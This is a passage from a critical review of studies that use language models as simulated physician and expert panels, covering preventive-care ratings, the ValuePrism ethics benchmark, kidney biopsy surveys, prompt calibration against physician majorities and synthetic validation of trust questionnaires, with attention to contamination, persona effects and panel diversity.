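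The shorter visit increased the spread of ratings in both the real and simulated panels, but the simulated increase was only about a quarter as large (0.15 compared with 0.62 for the woman). Avnat and colleagues interpret the increase as a loss of consistency under time pressure in both physicians and models. A simpler explanation for at least part of it is the upper limit of the rating scale. In the long visit, eight of the woman's 13 services had a mean above 4.5, and ratings that close to the top of the scale cannot differ much. In the shorter visit, the ratings moved towards the middle, where they had more room to vary.

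### What the models may have remembered

Zhang and colleagues' table of ratings has been freely available since July 2020, years before any of the seven models was released. Others have written about the survey, including the American Academy of Family Physicians in *How do primary care physicians prioritize preventive services?*. The models may therefore have been trained on the results. Avnat and colleagues acknowledge this and say that telling the models to reason as of May 2017 cannot guarantee that they do so.

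Tests give reason to doubt that such instructions work reliably. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports that they worked for about 82.5% of questions that asked directly about a later fact, but for only 19.2% of questions where the later fact affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them came later. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on at most 15% of these indirect questions, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, succeeded on about 70%.

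However, reasoning doesn't always help. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to think step by step, and its success on indirect questions fell from 51% to 25%. They suspect the extra reasoning led the model to draw on later events. Having the model first restate its cutoff date raised success to 65%.

No item in the preventive care survey asks about the published results, but, as with the indirect questions, those results could still influence a rating. The models evidently did not reproduce the published table, or they would have matched the ratings far better for services on which physicians were divided. It is harder to rule out that they had learned the main finding, that physicians neglect diet and exercise. A model that had learned this might well exaggerate it, as most of these models did. New, unpublished patient cases would provide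 a cleaner test.

### What the personas contributed

Avnat and colleagues had only the published totals and averages for the real physicians. They could compare the two panels service by service, but they could not check whether a persona answered like the physicians it resembled, or whether physicians who skip diet advice also skip cancer screening. Drawing each attribute separately would also produce about 12 simulated physicians under 40 with more than 20 years in practice. The researchers acknowledge this known weakness of the method.

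Zhang and colleagues found that none of sex, age, years in practice, working hours or department significantly predicted the physicians' ratings. A sample of 137 could have missed small effects, but most of the disagreement among the physicians must have come from other sources. The personas described the physicians by almost exactly these characteristics, so even a model that perfectly predicted the typical answer for each persona would have reproduced very little of the real spread.

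Some of the variation among the simulated physicians may reflect stereotypes about, say, older or part-time doctors, and some may be random differences between runs. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which used simulated experts in security surveys, reports that repeating an identical persona prompt gave answers that only partly overlapped.

Avnat and colleagues do not report a no-persona control. Running each model 137 times without a persona would show whether the personas improved the ranking or widened the spread of answers. If GPT-5-mini still recommended discussing diet in about 40 of those runs, the apparent minority of diet-minded physicians would be due to chance. Repeating a single persona 137 times would separate the effect of having any persona from the effect of varying it. Without these controls, the study shows how well the models answered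 the survey in a physician's role, but not whether 137 descriptions were any better than one.

### Saving life-years and simulating physicians

Avnat and colleagues also scored each panel by the estimated life-years gained per service rated 4 or 5. One model scored higher than the physicians in the woman's long visit, and four did in each of the other scenarios. The researchers present this as better prioritisation. That may be right for a tool that advises doctors, but a simulated panel is supposed to reproduce the physicians' choices, including poor ones.

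The two goals conflicted most clearly in the man's short visit. GPT-4.1-mini achieved the best result of any model in any scenario, 2.43 life-years per chosen service, compared with about 1.55 for the physicians. But its ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with the physicians', the lowest of all 28 comparisons. GPT-5-mini came closest to the physicians on diet, exercise and weight loss, and in the short visits its life-years score did not differ significantly from theirs.

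Models could neglect diet and weight loss, which promise large gains, and still score well because the score is an average per choice, which favors short lists. Avnat and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between average and total in one of their prompts, with five services worth 0.80, 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.10 life-years. Choosing the best two gives an average of 0.55 and a total of 1.10, while choosing the best four lowers the average to 0.40 but raises the total to 1.60. For the man, a doctor who discussed only smoking would score almost five life-years per choice. In all four scenarios, panels that chose fewer services tended to score higher, with correlations between -0.74 and -0.97.

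In a separate experiment, the researchers dropped the personas, showed the models the physicians' mean ratings and asked for better ones. The models made modest gains in the long visits, but in the short visits they typically matched the physicians or did worse. GPT-4.1-mini scored 1.58 for the man's short visit when told the visit's length, far below the 2.43 it scored when playing a physician. The instructions asked for a balance between the average and the total, which discouraged very short lists. The results for one of the three prompts are unreliable because the supplement lists values for the woman and the man that are identical to six decimal places, apparently through a copying error.

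The physicians' low ratings for diet and exercise may not be mistakes. The life-years estimates ignore quality of life, and nearly half of the physicians said that a patient's likelihood of following advice mattered to their choice. Zhang and colleagues note that advice on diet and exercise rarely works without an intensive programme of 9 to 12 months, whereas 3% to 17% of attempts to quit smoking succeed. Some physicians may also regard weight and diet as part of controlling blood pressure. Researchers surveying real physicians can ask about such reasons. In the simulation, most of the models gave diet and exercise low ratings almost every time, so their ratings offer little insight into why a third of real physicians would spend part of their five minutes on diet and exercise.

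## Twelve models and 25 physicians deciding ethical dilemmas

Guidelines recommend the services in the preventive care survey, but they do not settle ethical dilemmas. Payal Chandak and colleagues built ValuePrism, a test made of such dilemmas, for *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (first posted in May 2026 and revised that November). They presented 50 cases to 12 language models and 25 physicians, then estimated from the choices how much weight each gave to four ethical values. The cases were new, so the models could not have learned the physicians' answers in training.

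### Fifty cases with two defensible options

In one case, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator after severe bleeding on both sides of the brain. She may survive with serious disability, but nobody can yet predict its extent. Her parents want all life-sustaining treatment, while several clinicians think the procedures and sedation have become disproportionate. The physician must either continue intensive care or remove the breathing tube that day and provide comfort care. Hospital policy and state law permit both, and the case description rules out a time-limited trial as a compromise.

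The four values come from principlism, the standard framework of medical ethics. Autonomy is the patient's right to make informed decisions about their own care. Beneficence is the duty to promote the patient's well-being, nonmaleficence the duty to avoid foreseeable harm, and justice the duty to treat patients and distribute resources among them fairly. Each option is tagged as promoting, violating or being neutral towards each value. Every case must put at least two values at stake, and the options must differ on every value at stake. No case may pair an option that has only advantages with one that has only drawbacks. Autonomy conflicts with nonmaleficence in 28 of the 50 cases, but justice does so in only 12.

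GPT-5.2 drafted the cases, basing them on patient cases in the biomedical literature. A program discarded drafts that resembled earlier ones too closely. GPT-5.2 then criticised each draft in four roles (a clinician, an ethics professor, a medical editor and an expert on decisions), revised it once and added the tags. Chandak and colleagues made the feedback optional because in early trials, when they told the model to address every criticism, it rewrote the cases until they lost their clinical detail.

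These checks let through many unsuitable cases. Physicians had time to review 110 of the 287 drafts that completed the process, and they rejected 60. Some of the rejected cases depended mainly on medical evidence, some had a clear answer once the reviewer considered who had the authority to decide, and others were contrived. Of the 50 cases they kept, the physicians edited 24, typically changing 42% of the words in the description, and they corrected the tags in 18. A second physician, who did not know what the first had changed, had to approve every case. Without this review, the choices measured would often have had little to do with values.

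Because the cases were chosen to be balanced, the physicians' disagreement on them does not show how often physicians disagree in ordinary practice.

### One generic physician, asked ten times

Each model received the instruction "You are an experienced physician providing medical advice to your patient" and had to recommend one of the two options. Chandak and colleagues wanted to find out what values models bring to medical advice, so they did not assign the models ages, specialties or careers. This is the simplest kind of simulated panel, in which a model answers repeatedly in one generic role. None of their experiments included a control without a persona.

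The 12 models came from 12 companies and included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which have since been overtaken. In January 2026, each model answered every case ten times at a temperature of 1, for a total of 6,000 answers, nine of which were refusals.

The 25 physicians worked in the United States, mostly at academic medical centres, and ranged from third-year residents to emeritus professors. They answered each case once, in an unpaid online survey that took about an hour. The researchers recruited them by direct outreach, so they are a convenience sample and may not represent physicians in the United States or elsewhere. Those who volunteered may also have stronger views about ethics than their colleagues.

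### Divided physicians and consistent models

The physicians often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.244, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. With two options, two physicians would agree about 50% of the time by chance, so this kappa means that two randomly chosen physicians made the same choice in roughly 62% of cases (50% plus 0.244 × 50%). In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the votes.

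To compare this disagreement with the variation in a model's repeated answers, Chandak and colleagues calculated the entropy of the choices in each case,

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share choosing the first option. It is 0 when all choices are the same and 1 when they split evenly. The physicians' median was 0.855, which corresponds to a vote of 18 to 7. The models' entropy was usually at or near zero and averaged about 0.21. For the median model, at least 90% of the answers agreed in 80% of cases.

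The forced choice does not explain this consistency. When the researchers stopped requiring a recommendation, ten of the models still gave one 99% of the time and were almost as consistent as before. Rewording the cases also made little difference. The researchers paraphrased the phrases that expressed a value and tested three models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. On average, fewer than 9% of answers departed from the model's usual choice, compared with 3% when the text was unchanged. Reversing the meaning, for example by having the patient prefer the other treatment, changed far more answers. The models were therefore responding to the content of the cases, and a researcher could not create a realistic range of opinion by rephrasing the question.

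For every model, the entropy of its repeated answers correlated only weakly with the entropy of the physicians' answers. The variation in a model's answers therefore gave little indication even of which cases divided physicians.

The written explanations were more balanced than the choices, mentioning an average of 86% of the values at stake in a case. Someone preparing a survey could use the explanations to collect arguments for both options, but not to estimate how many physicians find each argument decisive.

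### From choices to a value profile

The estimation method starts by turning the tags into numbers: +1 if an option promotes a value, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it violates the value. For each case $i$ and value $v$, the difference between the options is

$$\Delta_{i,v} = \text{tag}(\text{option 1}, v) - \text{tag}(\text{option 2}, v).$$

The result runs from −2 to +2 and is positive if the value favours option 1. A logistic model then relates the four differences to the probability $p_i$ of choosing option 1:

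$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = w_A\Delta_{i,A} + w_B\Delta_{i,B} + w_N\Delta_{i,N} + w_J\Delta_{i,J}.$$

The weights $w$ describe how strongly autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice influence the decision. The order of the options was random, so there should be no general preference for option 1, and the formula has no intercept (constant term) to allow for one. The predicted probability is therefore 50% when the weighted values balance. A program finds the weights that make the observed choices across all 50 cases most probable. For a language model, the data are the shares of its ten answers, and for a physician they are 50 single choices. The pooled physician profile uses the votes of all 25.

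One ValuePrism case, about a psychiatric hold, sets beneficence and nonmaleficence against autonomy and justice. Suppose option 1 is to keep the patient in hospital against her will and option 2 is to let her leave. The following tags are invented for the calculation.

| Value | Keep in hospital | Let her leave | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Violates (−1) | Promotes (+1) | −2 |
| Beneficence | Promotes (+1) | Neutral (0) | +1 |
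| Nonmaleficence | Promotes (+1) | Violates (−1) | +2 |
| Justice | Neutral (0) | Promotes (+1) | −1 |

If the weights are 0.42 for autonomy, 0.31 for beneficence, 0.14 for nonmaleficence and 0.10 for justice, the right-hand side of the formula is

$$-2(0.42) + 0.31 + 2(0.14) - 0.10 = -0.35.$$

The probability of keeping the patient is then $1/(1+e^{0.35})$, or about 41%.

Weights on this scale are hard to interpret, so Chandak and colleagues convert them into shares that sum to 1. They use the softmax function,

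$$\pi_v = \frac{e^{w_v/T^*}}{\sum_u e^{w_u/T^*}}, \qquad T^* = 0.262.$$

The exponentials of the four weights above are about 4.97, 3.27, 1.71 and 1.46. Dividing each by their total gives a value profile of 44% autonomy, 29% beneficence, 15% nonmaleficence and 13% justice, almost exactly the pooled physicians' profile. The same calculation with GPT-5.2's profile gives a 68% probability of keeping the patient.

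To set the constant $T^*$, the researchers invented 500 decision-makers with known priorities, simulated their choices and recovered the weights. They then selected the value that best reproduced the original priorities. $T^*$ is also called a temperature, but it is unrelated to the randomness of a model's answers.

The percentages are easy to overinterpret. The pooled physicians' profile gives autonomy 43.7% and beneficence 28.6%. If one option promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, the other does the reverse, and nothing else is at stake, this profile implies that only about 56% of votes would go to the option that respects autonomy. For GPT-5.2, with 6.1% and 67.6%, the figure is about 22%. Since its repeated answers rarely varied, this should be read as choosing autonomy in about a fifth of such cases rather than wavering within each one. Details that the four tags leave out must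 determine which cases those are.

A profile also depends on how closely the choices follow the tags. Doubling all four weights in the example would preserve their ratios but raise autonomy's share from 44% to 61%. A flat profile can come from someone who weighs the values equally or from someone whose choices the tags barely explain.

The researchers tested whether each decision-maker's weights differed from one another by more than chance. The weights did for 10 of the 12 models but only 11 of the 25 physicians. This does not show that models have firmer priorities than physicians, because the test treats a model's ten answers to a case as independent. If all ten are the same, the test statistic is ten times what a single set of answers would give.

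### Too little weight on autonomy

To measure how far apart two profiles are, Chandak and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac12\sum_v P_v\log_2\frac{P_v}{M_v} + \tfrac12\sum_v Q_v\log_2\frac{Q_v}{M_v}, \qquad M_v = \frac{P_v+Q_v}{2}.$$

Divergence is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no overlap. The last column of the table gives each model's divergence from the pooled physicians.

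| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled physicians | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 0.016 |
| Mistral Large | 22.1% | 32.7% | 21.1% | 24.1% | 0.043 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.9% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 25.6% | 0.094 |
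| Ernie 4.5 VL | 17.3% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 39.7% | 0.095 |
| GLM 4.6 | 11.1% | 51.9% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 0.108 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 19.1% | 66.5% | 6.3% | 8.1% | 0.109 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% | 0.128 |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% | 0.149 |
| Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% | 0.150 |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% | 0.167 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% | 0.176 |

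The researchers compared these figures with the distance between each physician and a pooled profile of the others. Over many resamplings of the panel, 95% of the physicians' distances were below 0.147. Eight models were also below that limit. Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro narrowly exceeded it, and Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 exceeded it by more. These four models gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8%.

Most models are within the physicians' range on this measure, but a single distance doesn't show the direction in which they differ. All 12 models gave autonomy less weight than the pooled physicians did. Individual physicians' weights for autonomy ranged from 16.7% to 81.3%, and six models were below that range, including Llama 4 Maverick and GLM 4.6, which were within the physicians' range on distance. Claude Opus 4.5 gave nonmaleficence more weight than any physician did, as did DeepSeek Chat for justice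 and Qwen 3 Max and GPT-5.2 for beneficence. In total, nine of the 12 models were outside the physicians' range on at least one value. Another physician from the same population would have at most a 31% chance of being outside it, because there are eight extremes (a highest and a lowest for each value) and a 1 in 26 chance of setting each.

A hierarchical statistical model also suggests a larger gap. It estimates each physician's weights separately while drawing them towards the group average. With this method, autonomy had a weight of 55.8% in the physicians' group profile, and eight language models had a probability above 85% of being further from the physicians' average than almost all physicians were. The researchers point out that the method narrows the physicians' range, because each physician gave only one answer per case.

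A model's profile can change between versions. When the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it was even more consistent than GPT-5.2, with nearly unanimous answers in 46 of 50 cases. It gave autonomy 12.0%, and its divergence of 0.141 was just inside the physicians' limit. Its usual recommendation differed from its predecessor's in six cases.

### When physicians disagree about the tags

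All these profiles depend on the tags, and physicians often disagreed about which tags to assign. Eight physicians who had helped build the benchmark tagged every case again without seeing the original tags. Pairs of physicians chose the same tag 59% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, was 0.527. Most disagreements were about whether an option affected a value at all. Only 17% were contradictions in which one physician thought the option promoted a value and the other thought the option violated that value.

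Chandak and colleagues then replaced an original tag wherever a majority of the new ratings agreed on a different one. This changed only 38 of the 400 tags, but when they estimated the profiles again, the most important value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, and the full order of the four values stayed the same for only two. Small changes in tagging can therefore overturn a statement such as "this model puts beneficence first", which matters if someone later uses a profile as a target for adjusting a model.

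The comparison with physicians was more stable. When the models were ranked by their distance from the pooled profile, 59 of the 66 pairs kept their order. Gemini and Mistral were still the closest, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro the furthest. In a separate test, the researchers randomly changed some of the non-neutral tags to neutral. Even when they changed 30% of them, the models' weight on autonomy moved by an average of 4.6 percentage points, less than the weight on any other value. The physicians' average weight on autonomy was about 26 points higher than the models', so missing tags of this kind are unlikely to explain the gap.

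### Could one model play several physicians?

A researcher could try to restore the spread by giving each simulated physician fixed values, as Bang, Kim and Min did for simulated Americans. Chandak and colleagues leave this for future work. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested something similar by adding a patient's stated preferences to two medical vignettes. He asked GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for a recommendation and a 1-to-5 rating of how aggressive the treatment was.

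Without a stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude and Gemini averaged 2. All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. Statements about autonomy had the smallest effect, about a third of a point. This was a small pilot with one answer per condition, and the models rated their own recommendations. It also tested patients' wishes, which differ from physicians' convictions. Still, the results suggest that a model can mention the values in its prompt without giving them much weight.

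### Could several models form a panel?

A dozen models might supply the variety that one lacks if each has its own value profile. *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, an earlier version of the ValuePrism paper with 20 physicians, stated that the models as a group matched the physicians' diversity of values. In the latest version, Chandak and colleagues calculated the average divergence between pairs of models and between pairs of physicians. The averages differed by 0.014, and randomly reshuffling the groups produced a difference at least that large 69% of the time.

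This result does not show that the two groups are equally diverse. In the earlier version, the average divergence was 0.109 among physicians and 0.092 among models, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference (models minus physicians) was −0.068 to 0.033. The models could therefore be much less diverse than the physicians, or somewhat more diverse.

Even if the models were as diverse as the physicians, their answers might not cover the same range of views. The published profiles give the following averages, with standard deviations in percentage points.

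| Value | Average of 12 models | Standard deviation | Average of 25 physicians | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 16% | 8 | 42% | 19 |
| Beneficence | 40% | 18 | 29% | 16 |
| Nonmaleficence | 19% | 13 | 15% | 11 |
| Justice | 24% | 14 | 13% | 9 |

The models varied somewhat more than the physicians on three of the values, but less than half as much on autonomy, which divided the physicians most. A panel of these 12 models would include no equivalent of the six physicians who gave autonomy more than 55%. It would also greatly overstate how much the 25 physicians cared about justice.

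The models were also more alike in their decisions than in their profiles. Pairs of models made the same choice in 60% to 92% of cases, and pairs of physicians did so in 38% to 82%. Even the two models that agreed least agreed about as often as an average pair of physicians. Chandak and colleagues note that models can agree on many cases while having different profiles. But the results of a vignette study depend on how many respondents choose each option, and by that measure a panel of models would still show too much agreement.

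Single cases can give a more favourable impression. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* summarises a 2026 paper by Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues about a young woman with anorexia who refuses food supplements while in hospital with heart complications. Asked whether to place a feeding tube against her will, 47% of clinicians emphasised her autonomy and 53% the duty to prevent imminent harm. Fourteen language models also gave conflicting answers. Models can therefore disagree about a contested case, but one example cannot show whether they disagree about the right cases or in the right proportions.

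*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) measures most directly what extra models add, though not in medicine. It used three sets of 1,000 language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. For each question, 100 people had given answers, and they often disagreed. Each of the 32 models answered every question once, and the study compared the shares of models and people choosing each option.

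They expressed the result as the number of human answers that would have come equally close:

$$\nu = \frac{J}{\mathcal{E}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the average squared error of the models' shares, and $J$ is the error expected from asking one random person per question. Asking $m$ people reduces the expected error to $J/m$, so $J/\mathcal{E}$ is the number of people who would match the models' error. On one set, $J$ was about 0.454 and the 32 models' error was 0.197, so the whole panel was equivalent to 2.3 people. On the other two sets, it was equivalent to 3.75 and 3.4 people.

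Averaging more models reduces only the errors that differ between them, so a misreading shared by most of them remains. Li, Yu and Li estimated that even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people on the first three sets. On a fourth set, in which a different group of 32 models judged whether online comments were toxic, the panel was worth about 1.5 people. None of these tasks involved professional ethics, and the models were not playing different people, so the figures can't be transferred to ValuePrism. They do show that the number of models in a panel is a poor guide to how much information it provides.

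*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) examines a clinical task on which competent professionals also differ. Sixteen models played an experienced supervisor of psychotherapists and wrote interpretations of 15 invented patients. They could choose among ten therapeutic approaches, from cognitive-behavioural to psychodynamic. The researchers converted the texts into numerical representations of their meaning and calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct texts a collection is equivalent to. With 16 models, the score could range from 1, if all the texts were the same, to 16, if they had nothing in common.

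The average was 1.69, compared with 1.43 when the researchers ran a single model repeatedly. Fifteen more models added about a quarter of one distinct interpretation. The models also did not disagree more about the cases that a psychotherapist had written to allow several readings. This resembles the weak relationship between model and physician entropy in ValuePrism. The absolute scores call for caution, because texts about the same patient with the same prescribed structure will look similar whoever writes them. Vega-Barbas and colleagues had no interpretations from human therapists to compare, so it is unclear whether 16 therapists would have scored 2 or 10.

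A carefully chosen panel may do better than a random one. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two with weaker models that made different errors. This improved both the accuracy of the majority vote and the match to the human distribution, but they needed human answers to choose the replacements. In ValuePrism, too, a researcher would need physicians' answers to know that a panel with more models like Gemini 3 Pro and fewer like GPT-5.2 would be more realistic.

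*The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) treats nine models from eight laboratories as a panel of experts on political positions, alongside one set of ratings by the author. A round of human ratings to check the panel's validity is planned but has not been done. Until it is done, agreement among the nine models could reflect either the facts or a shared mistake.

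## Kidney biopsies, patient autonomy and a trust questionnaire

Researchers often compare a language model with a real panel by reducing the panel's answers to one reference answer per question, usually the most common one. Two 2025 studies did this, one about kidney biopsies and one about patient autonomy. A third study, from 2026, had simulated and human experts separately judge the items of two new questionnaires about trust. Only the trust study gave its models individual personas.

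### When to take a kidney biopsy

A kidney biopsy shows which disease a patient has, but it can cause serious bleeding. About one patient in 300 then needs a further procedure or loses the kidney, and about one in 2,000 dies. Guidelines leave much of the decision to the doctor. *An International Study of Variation in Attitudes to Kidney Biopsy Practice* (Toal, Hill and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,181 kidney specialists (nephrologists) in 83 countries. They read seven vignettes and rated whether each patient needed a biopsy, from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". In four more questions, they gave the limits beyond which they would not go ahead, such as the highest acceptable blood pressure. Each answer earned 0 to 4 points, so the total ran from 0 to 44, with higher scores for doctors readier to take a biopsy.

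*Large Language Models' Clinical Decision-Making on When to Perform a Kidney Biopsy* (2025), by much the same team, put these 11 questions to eight models between March and June 2024. The survey results were still unpublished, so they could not have been in the models' training data. The researchers used no personas, although they gave GPT-4 alone an introductory prompt for context. They removed the words "in your opinion" from the questions, so the models were giving medical answers rather than simulating nephrologists. Each model answered the questionnaire in a single session. All eight are now far behind the best current models.

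| Respondent | Matches with the most common answer (of 11) | Score (0–44) |
|---|---|---|
| Average nephrologist | 5.6 | 24.2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 6 | 23 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 22–24 |
| MedLM | 5 | 11 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 29 |
| Claude 3 | 4 | 34 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 2 | 23 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2 | 22 |
| Mistral | 0 | – |

The two OpenAI models matched the nephrologists' most common answer on six of the 11 questions, about as often as a typical nephrologist would. The most common answer to each question attracted between 31.6% and 66.5% of the nephrologists, and adding up these shares gives 5.6 expected matches for a nephrologist chosen at random. The other six models matched less often. GPT-4's score is slightly inflated because it gave two answers at once to two questions and got credit for both. Mistral had no matches, partly because it answered none of the seven vignettes.

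A model could get a realistic total score while giving unrealistic answers. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 23, the same as someone who always gives the most common answer, but it would "definitely" biopsy a patient with shrunken kidneys, where the most common answer was "probably not". Its lower scores on other questions offset this. Copilot also scored 23, though only two of its answers matched the most common ones.

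The models' scores varied more than the nephrologists' did. The standard deviation of the seven available model scores is about 7.1, compared with 4.3 among the nephrologists, although the averages are close (23.6 and 24.2). Most of this spread comes from two models. MedLM, Google's medical model, was as cautious as the most cautious 1% of nephrologists, and Claude 3 was more inclined to biopsy than 99% of them. So combining models from different companies can produce too much variety as well as too little. Each model completed only one session, so the study could not measure how much a model's own answers vary.

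Toal and colleagues concluded that the models came closer to the nephrologists on questions where the nephrologists agreed, but the evidence for this is thin. Across the 11 questions, the correlation between the share of nephrologists giving the most common answer and the number of models matching it is about 0.42, which could easily arise by chance with so few questions. The clearest exception is the question on the INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. Just over half of the nephrologists set the limit at 1.2, but all eight models chose 1.4 or 1.5.

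Using a single reference answer for the whole world counted ordinary regional practice as an error, as in those eight mismatches. The median INR limit was 1.4 in North America and Asia, and French guidelines published after the survey allow a biopsy at any INR below 1.5. Similarly, five models set the blood pressure limit at 140, which was the median answer in South America, Asia and Africa but did not match the most common answer worldwide, 160.

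Personas might not have helped much. Toal and colleagues found higher scores among men, younger doctors and those who performed biopsies more often, but their regression on such characteristics explained only 5.3% of the variation.

### Adjusting models to a physician panel

In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu and colleagues (2025) not only compared three models with a real panel but also adjusted them towards the panel's answers. Five physicians from emergency medicine, surgery and radiology answered 44 invented yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy. One case asked whether an ambulance crew should take a 79-year-old man to hospital when he has chest pain and a history of heart attacks but refuses help from the crew, which his wife called. For each case, the calibration target was the answer that at least three of the five physicians gave.

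The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, all since overtaken by newer models. The prompts included some role-playing, but the researchers did not create a separate persona for each respondent. The table shows how often each model matched the physicians' majority, along with its Cohen's kappa, the version of kappa for two sets of answers.

| Model | Matches before | Kappa before | Matches after | Kappa after |
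|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 of 44 | 0.32 | 39 of 44 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 of 44 | 0.00 | 38 of 44 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26 of 44 | 0.14 | 40 of 44 | 0.82 |

Before the adjustment, the models agreed with one another (0.73) almost as well as the physicians did (0.77), but they barely agreed with the physicians. They must have differed from the majority of physicians in many of the same cases, so a vote among the three models would not have fixed the problem. The researchers counted a missing answer as a "no", which may have contributed to this pattern if the models often declined to answer.

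Mugu and colleagues made the adjustment by reworking the prompts, leaving the models unchanged. For example, they asked for step-by-step reasoning, added worked examples or hints, and rephrased the questions. They continued until the number of mismatches stopped falling. In one case, a nine-year-old girl breaks her elbow at school and needs non-urgent surgery. Asked whether the surgeon can proceed, Gemini answered yes, because surgery was in the girl's interest. The researchers then had ChatGPT refine the question, which became whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority". Gemini now answered no, because the girl's parents had to consent.

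The new wording nearly states the deciding consideration. Gemini could evidently apply the rule about parental consent once the question pointed to it, but this does not show that it had started to weigh autonomy as the physicians do. The original question was also ambiguous, since "can" might refer to medical need or legal authority.

A larger problem is that the researchers measured the improvement on the same 44 cases they had used to develop the prompts. Suppose someone answers by tossing a coin and gets a second and third try at every mismatch. They could expect to match 22 cases at first, 33 after the second try and 38 or 39 after the third, without learning anything. The real procedure was more sensible than tossing a coin, but only new cases could show how much of the gain would carry over to other cases. The reported significance tests confirm only that the answers changed.

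The models' final kappas, which measure agreement with the majority of physicians, are similar to the 0.77 between individual physicians. But the majority is easier to match, especially for physicians whose own votes helped form it. If about half of all answers were yes, a kappa of 0.77 implies that the average physician matched the majority in about 41 of the 44 cases. The adjusted models came close, matching it in 38 to 40.

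### Which questions about trust to keep

Boone, Loban and colleagues (2026) wrote two questionnaires about trust in paediatric emergency and surgical care, one with 22 items for families and one with 18 for physicians. Researchers usually ask experts whether each item is relevant before trying out such a questionnaire on respondents. In *Synthetic Content Validation of Pediatric Trust Instruments Using Persona-Driven Large Language Models*, simulated professionals rated each item's relevance from 1 to 9, and an item passed if at least two thirds of a panel gave it 7 or more.

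Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each played several personas, including a paediatric surgeon, an emergency physician and a family representative. Each pairing of a model with a persona counted as one expert, giving 15 for the family questionnaire and nine for the physicians'. Three human experts rated the same items without seeing the simulated ratings. In this first round, the humans and models judged whether each item fitted its assigned aspect of trust, such as competence or caring. The humans took two weeks and the models took two hours.

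In the second round, the experts judged whether the items suited brief encounters in emergency and surgical care. The human panels grew to seven experts for the family questionnaire and five for the physician questionnaire. The researchers kept only Claude's personas because they judged its first-round ratings closest to the human ratings. That choice probably made the second-round agreement higher than it would have been with an arbitrarily chosen model.

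Over the two rounds, the panels reached the same verdict in 74 of 80 cases. Boone and colleagues report the results for individual items in an appendix, but the paper's average scores and agreement figures are enough to work out which panel rejected the other six.

| Round | Questionnaire | Only the humans would keep | Only the simulated experts would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Families | 2 of 22 | 0 |
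| First | Physicians | 2 of 18 | 0 |
| Second | Families | 0 | 2 of 22 |
| Second | Physicians | 0 | 0 |

All four disputed items in the first round came from the sections on what builds trust, and both in the second came from the section on families' experiences. The researchers describe a tendency towards "synthetic optimism", in which simulated experts rate items more favourably than humans do. The average simulated rating was higher in six of eight comparisons, but only one difference was statistically significant, and eight independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time. In the first-round verdicts, however, the simulated panel was stricter than the human panel on all four disputed items.

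The two second-round disagreements also depend on the pass mark. Four of the seven human experts rated each of these items as relevant, a majority but less than two thirds. Under a simple majority rule, the human and simulated panels would have agreed on all 40 items in that round, even though three human experts had doubts about each of these two.

The most informative difference concerned an item asking whether the doctor had been honest about the child's condition. Both panels rated it highly, with relevance scores of 0.97 and 0.94 out of 1, but four of the seven human experts said in their comments that they wanted to remove it because another item already asked about transparency. A researcher who relied on the ratings alone would have kept it. Rating items one at a time does not reveal duplicates, whoever does the rating. The researchers required human approval for every change.

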